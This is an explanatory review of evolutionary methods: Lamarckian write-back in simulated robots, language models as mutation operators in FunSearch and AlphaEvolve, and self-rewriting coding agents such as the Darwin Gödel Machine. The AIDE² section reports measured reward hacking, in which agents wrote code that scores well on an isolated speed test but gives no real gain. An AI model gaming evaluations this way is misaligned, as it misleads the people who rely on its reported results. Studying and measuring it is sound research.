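Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) made the clearest measurement of what write-back adds, in *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*. They evolved simulated robots made of up to ten blocks and motorised hinges. Both the body and the controller, a set of numerical weights that drives the hinges, could evolve. The robots had 40 simulated seconds to reach two target points in order, and scored higher for covering the distance by a short path.

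Every newborn robot first spent 280 trials adjusting its weights. In the Lamarckian system, the learned weights then overwrote the inherited ones, and offspring received a mutated copy. In the comparison system, offspring received a mutated copy of the weights their parent was born with. Luo and colleagues call the comparison system Darwinian, but it is Baldwinian in the terms of the table above because its robots also learned. Robots learned just as much in both systems, so the experiment measures only the effect of passing on learned weights.

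After 30 generations, the average fitness of the Lamarckian populations was about 25% higher than that of the other system, over 20 runs of each. They reached the other system's final level by about generation 14, which saved 112,000 learning trials per run. As expected, Lamarckian robots performed better before they had learned anything, and they also gained more from learning.

A learned controller suits the body it was learned in. In both systems, offspring scored higher the more their bodies resembled their parents', and this link was stronger with write-back. The variety of bodies also fell faster and further in the Lamarckian populations. Luo and colleagues warn that this could leave a population with too little variation if conditions changed, but they did not test this.

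Learned traits could be written back into the robots' genes only because the robots had been designed for it. Hinton and Nowlan had pointed out that passing on a learned trait means working backwards from behaviour to the genes that would produce it, which is usually very hard. Turney ran into this problem with a program whose "genes" were settings for a learning algorithm, which produced a decision tree (a set of branching rules). Nobody knew how to compute settings that would reproduce a given tree.

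Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by storing the weights in a table with a row for each of 440 possible hinge positions. Each hinge uses the row for its position, so learned weights can be written back to that row. Offspring also inherit the rows that their parent's body did not use, and a descendant with a different body may use them.

### When inherited learning is out of date

What a parent learned may be wrong by the time its offspring need it. Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023) simulated this in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, using agents whose behaviour is a string of ten bits. The environment is also a string of ten bits, and an agent's fitness is the share of bits that match. Agents collect resources at a rate set by their fitness and divide when they have enough. Those that can learn use some resources to try flipping a bit, and flip it back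 if they then collect resources more slowly.

In one experiment, the environment was scrambled every 100 time steps, about as often as the agents replicated. Average fitness over 20 runs was 0.670 for Lamarckian agents, 0.601 for Baldwinian agents and 0.517 for Darwinian agents. Random strings would match half the bits on average, so the Darwinian agents hardly adapted. The Baldwinian agents' inherited strings scored only 0.506, so their advantage came almost entirely from what each agent learned for itself.

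The order depends on how many resources each type needs to replicate. Thomsen and Rasmussen also let the three types compete in one population and made replication take more resources for agents that learn, reasoning that they need more machinery. When Lamarckian agents needed at least 1.2 times as many resources to replicate as Baldwinian ones, and Baldwinian ones at least 1.2 times as many as Darwinian ones, the Lamarckian agents usually lost in the fastest-changing environments, where the researchers had expected them to win.

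The tendency to learn could also evolve. In a constant environment, Lamarckian populations first became more inclined to experiment, then less. After about 500 time steps, every agent matched the environment perfectly and had stopped learning. Lamarckian agents in this model copy themselves without errors, so learning is their only source of variation. A population that had stopped learning could not adapt if the environment changed.

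Other studies have found mixed results on whether Lamarckian inheritance helps in changing environments. Paenke and colleagues (2007) found that it loses its advantage when the environment changes quickly, and Sasaki and Tokoro (1999) found that neural networks adapted better when they inherited less of what their parents had learned. But in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024), Luo, Miras and colleagues moved evolving robots between flat and rugged ground, and the Lamarckian robots adapted faster.

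de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, offer an explanation. They argue that write-back does harm only when two conditions hold together: the new environment calls for behaviour that conflicts with the old, and the agent cannot tell which environment it is in. They tested this with simulated soft robots that had to travel as far as possible, in populations of 100 over 100 generations. As in the 2023 robot experiments, all the robots learned, and the systems differed in whether offspring inherited the results.

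On rugged ground, write-back helped no matter how much the terrain changed between generations, but it helped most when the terrain stayed the same. A gait that works on one bumpy surface generally works on another. De Bruin and colleagues then put the robots on flat ground and reversed the required direction every generation. A controller's score for moving left was exactly the opposite of its score for moving right, and the robots without write-back now did better than those with it.

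In the final experiment, the robots had an extra input that indicated the required direction, and write-back became an advantage again. The inherited controllers still transferred badly for the first few generations, but then lineages evolved that used the signal and could move in either direction from birth. The sensor made no difference to the robots without write-back. Reinforcement learning, one of the two learning methods, went from the worst result of all to the best when combined with write-back and the sensor.

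Reversing the direction every generation is an especially harsh test, because what a parent learned is always wrong, whereas it would be right half the time if the direction were random. The experiment shows that write-back can do harm, but not how often ordinary changes would be this unfavourable.

### Write-back in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can write back by saving text. It may store notes about past tasks, add instructions to its own prompt, or save a working procedure as a "skill", a file that later copies can open. The model's weights usually stay the same. The agent can put a lesson directly into the text its successors will read, which avoids most of the difficulty that Hinton and Nowlan described.

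Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Agentic Context Engineering*. It keeps a "playbook" of short entries that the agent reads before each task. After each attempt, a language model draws lessons from what worked and what failed. Another language model call turns the lessons into new entries, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook. Counters record how often each entry has helped or harmed. In their experiments one playbook grew from task to task, but any copy of the agent that starts with the playbook inherits everything in it.

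They chose small additions because rewriting the whole text at each step can destroy it. In a test on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks that agents carry out through apps, a language model rewrote the agent's accumulated notes after every task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

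Copying the file is exact, so most of the loss happens when an agent turns experience into text. A note may record that a command worked but leave out the failed attempts, the reason for the choice or the version of the software. Successors cannot recover those details unless someone also kept the full record of the run. Information can also be lost in reading, because a successor running on a different language model may interpret the same note differently.

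The soft-robot results suggest that notes can stay useful if they tell the successor what to check. The note "Sort the dates with the day first" helps on one kind of file and does harm on another, like a controller that has learned to move right. "Check which date format the file uses, then sort" also tells the successor what to look for, much as the direction sensor did. This only works if the successor can tell the formats apart, and if the agent that wrote the note had met both kinds of file or had reason to expect them.

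## Language models as the source of mutations

In model-guided variation, a language model proposes changes that are still untested, unlike the lessons in an agent's saved notes. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman et al., 2022) used a language model to mutate programs. Google DeepMind later built the two best-known systems of this kind, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. FunSearch evolves a single Python function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file with hundreds of lines.

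### One generation of AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a program that trains an image classifier. The user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator, a function that returns one or more scores, such as the classifier's accuracy.

Each generation starts with a draw from a database of earlier programs. AlphaEvolve picks one parent to change and a few other programs as "inspirations". *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact rule that FunSearch uses. FunSearch groups programs whose scores match on every test input, then chooses group i with probability proportional to exp(s_i / T), where s_i is the group's score and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, a group that scores two points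 more than another is about 7.4 times as likely to supply a parent. A lower T favours the best groups more strongly. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

AlphaEvolve then builds a prompt, which in the classifier example contains an earlier program with an accuracy of 0.796, the current program with an accuracy of 0.862, and an instruction to suggest an improvement. Users can add equations, research papers or advice, and a language model can write some of the instructions. FunSearch's prompts are much sparser. They contain two functions in order of score, named versions 0 and 1, followed by the heading of an empty version 2 for the model to complete.

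The language model outputs an edit, usually as blocks of old code to find and new code to replace them. The example edit increases the number of blocks in the classifier's network from three to six. It also replaces the training method, Adam, with a variant called AdamW, on the grounds that AdamW is generally better. That suggestion came from the language model's own training, not from the two programs' scores.

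AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the result. A full test can take around 100 hours of computing, so users can set AlphaEvolve to try new programs on small, easy tests first and run harder tests only on the programs that do well. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.

Finally, the new program and its scores go into the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a database that keeps only correct programs with high scores and balances score against variety in features such as length and complexity. FunSearch maintains variety by dividing its population into "islands". Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island.

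One program that AlphaEvolve evolved to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices was the product of 15 mutations. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, so that edits could not build on one another, results were worse on both problems they tested. AlphaEvolve's success therefore depends on accumulating edits as well as on having a good model.

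RelayEvolve, a later system described in *Relay, Don't Route* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), switches language models partway through a run. A cheap model first runs several separate searches in short blocks, while the system maintains a small set of programs that are good and different from one another. When further blocks barely improve this set, a stronger model continues the search from it, using it as the starting population. RelayEvolve had the highest average score in 11 of 12 combinations of task and budget.

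### The operator as a probability distribution

If a language model receives the same prompt twice, it will usually write two different programs. The variation operator is therefore best described as a probability distribution over offspring. *GraphIR* (2026), which presents a system for evolving neural-network designs, writes it as a distribution over child programs, given a prompt that contains the parent and its test results. Adding the model's training explicitly gives

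child ~ Q( · | parent, feedback; w)

where w stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. "Feedback" covers everything else in the prompt, including scores, error messages and other programs.

A uniform random change has a much simpler distribution. In a program of 50 instructions drawn from a set of 26, there are 50 × 25 = 1,250 ways to replace one instruction with a different one. Each resulting program has a probability of 1/1,250, regardless of the parent's score or purpose, and every other program has a probability of zero.

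A language model can produce programs of any length, but it is much more likely to produce some than others. It writes an edit one token at a time, and the probability of the whole edit is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an edit has 30 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, given the tokens before it. The model will write exactly this edit about 4% of the time. Choosing 30 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce it with probability 10^−150.

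This description also gives a way to measure how directed an operator is. The chance that an edit improves on its parent is

P(improvement) = Σ Q(c | parent, feedback; w), summed over every child c that scores higher than the parent

An operator is directed towards higher scores if this sum is larger than it would be for random changes. An experimenter can't add up the probabilities of all possible programs, but can estimate the sum by sampling many offspring and finding the fraction that improve.

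Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, took 36 moments at which a run had found a new best program and gave a language model the original prompt ten more times for each. Nearly all the new programs ran, and almost none was identical to the original. In the median case, they scored 76% of what the original had scored. Much of the improvement could therefore be reproduced, though almost always with a different program.

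The distribution changes during a run because the prompt changes. *GAE* (2026) criticises AlphaEvolve for keeping the same language model throughout a search, and introduces a system that also changes w by retraining the model on the evaluator's scores during the search. AlphaEvolve can learn from its search only through the prompt, which leaves out most of a lineage's history. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added in a typical run were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. They suggest putting the deleted lines in the prompt, which would change the distribution without retraining the model.

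### One program, two kinds of mutation

The difference is easiest to see in a very small program. In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin straight away. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A program gives every bin with enough room a score, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. FunSearch started from a standard rule called best fit, which takes one line:

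`return -(bins - item)`

Here `bins` lists the free space in each bin, and `item` is the size of the new item. If an item of size 30 arrives and three bins have 35, 60 and 100 units free, their scores are −5, −30 and −70. The item goes into the first bin and leaves 5 units free.

Changing a random character in this line would usually stop it from running. Genetic programming, the older method of evolving programs, avoids this by changing whole elements of an expression, such as a variable or an arithmetic sign. It could make six such changes here if it is allowed to replace either variable with the other, replace the arithmetic sign with any of the other three basic ones, or remove the minus sign at the front.

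| Random change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the inner minus with +, × or ÷ (three changes) | None, because the bins keep the same order |
| Replace `item` with `bins` | All bins tie, so the item goes into the first one with room |
| Replace `bins` with `item` | Invalid, because the program returns one number instead of a score for each bin |
| Remove the minus sign at the front | The item goes into the emptiest bin |

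None of the six is likely to help. Taking the first bin with room, another standard rule called first fit, did worse than best fit on all seven datasets in the FunSearch paper. Always choosing the emptiest bin usually wastes even more space.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, include the same line in a sample prompt for a language model. Next to it are a second program, the average number of bins that each one used, and an instruction to use fewer. The target is thus written into the prompt. A model might reply with something like this invented example:

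`gap = bins - item`
`return -gap - 50 * ((gap > 2) & (gap < 20))`

The new rule still gives tighter fits higher scores, but it subtracts 50 points from any bin that would be left with an awkward gap of 2 to 20. For the item of size 30, the scores become −55, −30 and −70. The item now goes into the second bin, which leaves 30 units free for something else. An item of size 34 would still go into the first bin, where it leaves a gap of only 1.

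FunSearch discovered rules that follow the same strategy. On the largest of four standard sets of problems, its rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for best fit. AlphaEvolve later evolved a similar scoring rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

The invented edit adds 14 elements to the original expression. If a random operator chose each from ten options, it would produce this exact addition once in 10^14 attempts, although many other expressions would work about as well. A language model can write it in one step because similar conditions are common in its training code. Most proposals still fail to help. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used about a million samples to get their results, and described the language model as "a source of diverse (syntactically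 correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas".

*EvoMO-SR* (2026) compares the two kinds of mutation in one system that evolves equations to fit data. Replacing the language model with an operator that swaps a random part of the equation for another random part made the results less accurate on both tasks tested, over five runs each. But *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) notes that random operators need almost no computation, so a search that uses them can make millions of attempts.

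### Fifteen models in the same loop

Since a language model's training shapes the distribution of mutations it proposes, different models should act as different mutation operators. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running 15 models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks. They ran each model twice on each task, with 30 generations per run and 10 offspring per generation, for a total of 72,000 candidates.

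The tasks came in pairs: finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities, writing prompts for summarizing or simplifying text, finding equations for two oscillating systems, and designing rules for two sets of bin-packing problems. The candidates are lists of cities in the route tasks, pieces of text in the prompt tasks, and programs in the equation and bin-packing tasks.

For each task, all the models started from the same population. The loop chose parents from the top fifth of the current population, with higher-scoring agents more likely to be chosen, and put them in the prompt with their scores. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model did without evolution by taking the best of 12 direct attempts.

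Models that did well without evolution tended to do well with it, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4o had the highest average score without evolution, 53.3 on a scale where 100 is best, and reached 77.4 after 30 generations. Mistral-24B, a much smaller model, went from 42.8 to 81.6, the best final average. DeepSeek-V3 was ahead after the first generation but finished behind both.

Zhang and colleagues explain these differences with two measurements of each step from parent to offspring. The local refinement rate is the share of valid offspring that score strictly higher than the parents in their prompt. It estimates the chance of improvement defined above, averaged over the parents used in a run and excluding offspring that fail to run. The parent-child distance is the average difference between offspring and those parents. For routes, it is the share of connections between cities that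 differ. For packing rules, it depends on how differently two programs score the same bins, so rewriting a program without changing its behaviour gives a distance of zero.

They then used regression to see how well these measurements accounted for final performance across 119 combinations of model and task. Each coefficient below is the change in final performance, in standard deviations, when one measurement rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

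| | Without refinement rate | With refinement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Performance without evolution | 0.233 | 0.144 |
| Parent-child distance | −0.329 | −0.024 |
| Local refinement rate | not included | 0.528 |
| R-squared | 0.204 | 0.367 |

With the refinement rate added, the regression accounted for over a third of the variation in final performance (R-squared), up from about a fifth. Models that made larger changes did worse, but this effect almost disappeared once the regression included the refinement rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that large changes do harm mainly because they improve on the parents less often. They call the successful models "local refiners".

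This result is partly expected, since both numbers come from the same runs. The best score normally rises when offspring beat their parents more often, so the refinement rate partly describes success and is not an independent cause of it. The regression also leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained.

The loop itself may also favour small changes. Only the top fifth of the population can become parents, so a large change that lowers the score at first is unlikely to lead to a higher score within 30 generations. In Avida, some harmful mutations were necessary steps towards better programs, but only over much longer runs.

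### When novelty helps

Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between the novelty of a model's candidates and its final performance, although one might expect more unusual candidates to widen the search and lead to better solutions. They measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. Average novelty accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in final performance and novelty in the first generation for about 0.2%, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

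Novelty did matter in combination with how widely a generation's candidates were spread out. Zhang and colleagues analysed 3,570 individual generations to see when a run was most likely to find a new best solution. With everything measured in standard deviations, the effect of novelty was

0.070 − 0.090 × spread

where a spread of 0 is average. When candidates were clustered one standard deviation more tightly than average, the effect was 0.16. It fell to zero at a spread of about 0.8, and at 1 it was slightly negative. Unusual candidates therefore helped when the search as a whole stayed within a small region. The effects are small, however, and the stage of the run mattered more, with new best solutions becoming much rarer in later generations.

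On the 60-city task, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B did about equally well without evolution. During evolution, Gemini's routes became more alike as they improved, while Mistral-7B kept producing novel routes that were no better.

To test cause and effect more directly, Zhang and colleagues had a weaker refiner produce some of the offspring. They paired models that had similar scores without evolution but different refinement rates, such as Mistral-24B and Mistral-7B for the 60-city task. As the weaker refiner's share increased, the refinement rate fell, and final performance dropped steeply and steadily on the 60-city task and on bin packing. The decline was smaller and less consistent on the task of writing summarization prompts. This is better evidence than the regression because the researchers changed the operator directly, but they acknowledge that swapping models changes more than the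 refinement rate.

The experiments also varied how much randomness the models used when writing. On the route tasks, settings with a higher refinement rate gave clearly better results for both models tested. On the equation tasks, the relationship was in the same direction but too weak to rule out chance.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the 15 models date from 2024 or earlier, and they include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. No one seems to have directly replicated the study with newer models, but several other studies from 2026 are relevant to the idea that good operators make local refinements.

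Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four program-evolution systems, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They had a language model assign every edit to one or more of nine types. The most common type was adjusting numerical settings, a very local change. But edits that changed a program's overall structure had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score, and those that added an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds, although there were only 104 of these.

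Much of the local refinement could also be done without a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimization method that needed only 24 tests. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program that the run eventually found. Language models may therefore be most useful for changing a program's structure, while a method that needs less computation adjusts the numbers.

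Luo, Huang and colleagues recorded 60 runs of 100 generations with two Qwen 3.5 models, one cheap and one strong. The first 20 generations produced 76% of the total improvement with the cheap model and 79% with the strong one. A typical run improved on its best program only seven times. These early gains match the decline over time that Zhang and colleagues found, but the improvement looks more like a few jumps than steady refinement.

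RelayEvolve's success in giving a cheaper model much of the work need not contradict the experiment with weaker refiners. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of offspring fixed, so every proposal from the weaker model replaced one from the stronger. RelayEvolve keeps the budget fixed, so using the cheaper model pays for more proposals. The cheaper Qwen model was also not much weaker in the first 20 generations, achieving between 82% and 101% of the strong model's improvement, depending on the task.

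A language model can also keep refining its work long after this stops being useful. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a language model that repeatedly edited the code for training another model. After its third major improvement, it ran about 500 more experiments, mostly on small variations of the code it already had, and gained little. A system that added a statistical estimate of where improvements were likely got clearly better results under the same test conditions. The language model could write useful new code, but it had no reliable way to tell when to stop refining and try something different.

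## Agents that rewrite their own code

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve programs that take no part in the editing. However good a bin-packing rule becomes, it has no effect on how the language model proposes the next one. A coding agent is different, because it can write the next version of itself. The parent then appears twice in the description of the variation operator:

child ~ Q_parent( · | parent, feedback; w)

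The parent inside the brackets is the code that the edit changes. The subscript is the same code acting as the editor, with its own tools, prompts and working procedure. The language model's weights, w, stay fixed in all the systems described here.

An edit to an agent's code can change how good later edits are. Suppose one proposal in ten improves an agent's score, so a lineage can expect about five improvements from 50 proposals. An early edit that raises the rate to one in five increases that to about ten, even if the edit doesn't improve the score when it first appears. An edit that breaks the agent's file-editing tool leaves the agent unable to edit itself. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful heritable variation "evolvability", and in self-editing agents it depends partly on the code that offspring inherit.

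### Programs that construct their own offspring

The idea is older than language models. Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College, uses the term "autoconstructive evolution" for systems in which each program contains both a solution to a problem and its own method of producing varied offspring. Avida's programs could in principle contain such methods. *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) reports that in practice they are generally built to copy themselves exactly, and variation comes from copying errors.

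AutoDoG creates a child by running one parent program with access to its own code and a second parent's. The running parent builds the child by copying, deleting, duplicating or randomising instructions. A population like this can easily stop evolving if a program that copies itself exactly also does fairly well on the problem, because its identical descendants fill the population. AutoDoG therefore has each new program produce several trial children, which must differ from the program and from one another. It replaces any program that fails this test with a random one.

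AutoDoG solved a programming exercise (replace the spaces in a text with line breaks and count the other characters) in 5–10% of runs, compared with about 50% for the best earlier methods. Its variation methods did seem to evolve, though Spector and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal because it comes from single runs. In one run of ordinary genetic programming, the edit distance between parents and children stayed below about 200. In one AutoDoG run, half the distances were below 20, but others reached nearly 2,500, in distinct clusters that probably represent different ways of reproducing. Spector (2017) described autoconstruction as "harder and less successful" than ordinary genetic programming, though perhaps with greater potential.

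AutoDoG's programs start out random and must evolve useful ways to vary their offspring, whereas an agent built on a language model can already write code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent that had a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The agent could rewrite its scaffold, the code around the model, including prompts, tools and the steps the agent follows. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version instead.

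The system ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. An iteration begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to become the parent.

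Next, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, then suggests one general improvement. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, o1 also receives the hidden tests for that task. The parent then makes the self-edit by implementing the suggestion in its own code. Better inherited tools can produce better offspring at this step.

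The new agent first attempts ten benchmark tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Promising agents then attempt more tasks, up to 200 in total on SWE-bench. The lenient admission rule mattered because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. Harmful mutations similarly led to EQU in Avida.

The agents could not edit the diagnosis step, the rule for choosing parents, the archive or the tests, and the language model's weights stayed fixed.

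With the language models of the time, the best evolved agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. The useful edits included viewing files by line, replacing exact strings instead of overwriting whole files, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. More precise file editing helps an agent with both benchmark tasks and its next self-edit. The design relies on this overlap because it tests agents only on coding tasks.

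### Removing self-improvement and the archive

Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the system, each with one part changed, to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores below are for a sample of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench score | Polyglot score | New agents able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
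| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

Without the archive, the agents made almost no progress. A poor edit became the starting point for all later edits, and the search could not go back to an earlier agent. Always choosing the best agent worked better but still fell well short of the full system.

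The version in which the first agent makes every edit tests whether self-improvement helps. It still achieved about three fifths of the full system's gain on each benchmark, so most of the progress did not require a better agent to make the edits. The remaining difference is less certain. On Polyglot it is five tasks out of 50, and there is only one result for each altered version, although three runs of the full system gave similar results.

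The last column measures editing more directly. About half of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with about a third when the first agent made every edit. Better editors probably broke their offspring less often, though the evolved code may also have become harder to break.

### An agent's score and its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that solve more tasks will have better descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants in completed searches. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. For the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), in which the best agent so far always makes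 the next edit, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27 respectively.

An agent's own score is therefore a poor guide to how good its descendants become. Coding skill and editing skill may still be related, because scores on a few dozen tasks are partly luck, which weakens any correlation. The best score among an agent's descendants also depends on how many descendants the search produced from it.

Wang and colleagues propose judging an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define clade-metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends. This score is unknown during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by dividing the total number of tests the clade's members have passed by the total number they have taken.

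In this invented family tree, agent R has two children, A and B:

| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Clade's tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | none | 3 of 10 (30%) | 37 of 80 (46%) |
| A | R | 5 of 10 (50%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| A1 | A | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| A2 | A | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| B | R | 4 of 10 (40%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| B1 | B | 5 of 10 (50%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
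| B2 | B1 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

A scores higher than B, but A's children are worse than A, while B's descendants improve with each generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would slightly favour A as a parent, with a weight of 0.17 against 0.13. The clade estimate puts B well ahead, at 55% to 40%. The estimate is an average, so it is lower than the 65% of B's best descendant. The system partly corrects for this by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

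The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses a parent by drawing a random number for each agent and taking the agent with the highest number. Each number is usually close to the agent's clade estimate but varies more if the clade has taken few tests, so an agent from a little-tested clade can be chosen even if its estimate is not the highest.

The clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant so that the estimate would not include the result it was meant to predict. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. With equal weights, the correlation falls to 0.51 on SWE-bench, not far above the 0.44 for the system that always uses its best agent, and rises to 0.87 on Polyglot.

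When both systems started from the same agent and used 800 task evaluations, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computation was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, although some of the reduction came from running edits and tests in parallel more efficiently.

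The benefits of evolvability may take many generations to appear, as with evolved mutation rates in Avida. Clade scores let selection act on evolvability by crediting an ancestor with these benefits, but only once they have appeared. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade score is its own score.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

An agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this problem by working only on coding tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself, in one editable program. The meta agent also decides what to change, so there is no fixed diagnosis step. In the main experiments, the agents did not control the tests or the rule for choosing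 parents.

They evolved these programs on two tasks: predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. They then moved the evolved programs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. For this test they kept the meta agent fixed and measured how much the best of up to 50 new task agents improved on the starting one.

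Over five runs, the original meta agent produced a median improvement of zero. Using both the evolved meta agent and the evolved task agent gave an improvement of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evolved meta agent alone gave 0.62, and the evolved task agent alone gave 0.10. This is strong evidence that agents can inherit evolvability, because replacing only the meta agent produced almost the full improvement. The evolved meta agents had added tools for tracking scores across generations and for saving notes about which changes had worked.

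But the starting score of zero exaggerates the gain. The first task agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning to format answers. The advantage of starting with evolved parts also shrank over longer runs in which the meta agents could keep editing themselves. After 200 iterations, programs that started with those parts scored 0.64 and those that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

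Dream-RSI, another 2026 system, instead improves the policy that guides its search and leaves the coding agent unchanged, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

### AIDE² and the test of a new editor

AIDE² evolves agents that do AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a higher score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system tested 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. Each candidate had the same budget, and the system kept a rewrite only if it beat the best agent so far on data hidden from the candidate. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

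The paper calls this recursive self-improvement, but the company's human-built agent did all the editing in the main run. Each accepted rewrite became the code that this agent edited next. AIDE² shares this fixed editor with the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent made every edit.

In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues gave the editor's job to the best agent from the first half of the main run and compared it with the human-built editor over three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved editor approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but three runs are too few to show that it is faster.

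The accepted rewrites also changed how the research agent searches. The first version always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final version keeps five strategies in use and regularly applies a different one to the best solution, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps several lineages available. The final version also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter.

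These gains carried over to four benchmarks not used to select the rewrites, including one on weather forecasting, which the original tasks did not cover. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, but an earlier agent from the same run did better than the final agent on two of them.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which here meant writing code that does well on an isolated speed test but does not deliver the gain in real use. The first agent did this in 55% of 38 test cases and the last in 32%, although the system had not selected for a reduction. The human-built agent did it in 39%, only three cases more than the last agent.

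In such comparisons, agents designed by other agents still rarely beat those designed by humans. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tested 39 configurations in which agents built other agents, and only five exceeded the average of the human-built baseline. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that the gains from automated design rarely justified the added costs.

### Better scaffolding or a better model

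*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes improving an agent's scaffold from updating its language model's weights. All the gains in this section came from changes to the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's first and best agents with models that the search had not used for testing, and the results show how much these gains can depend on the model.

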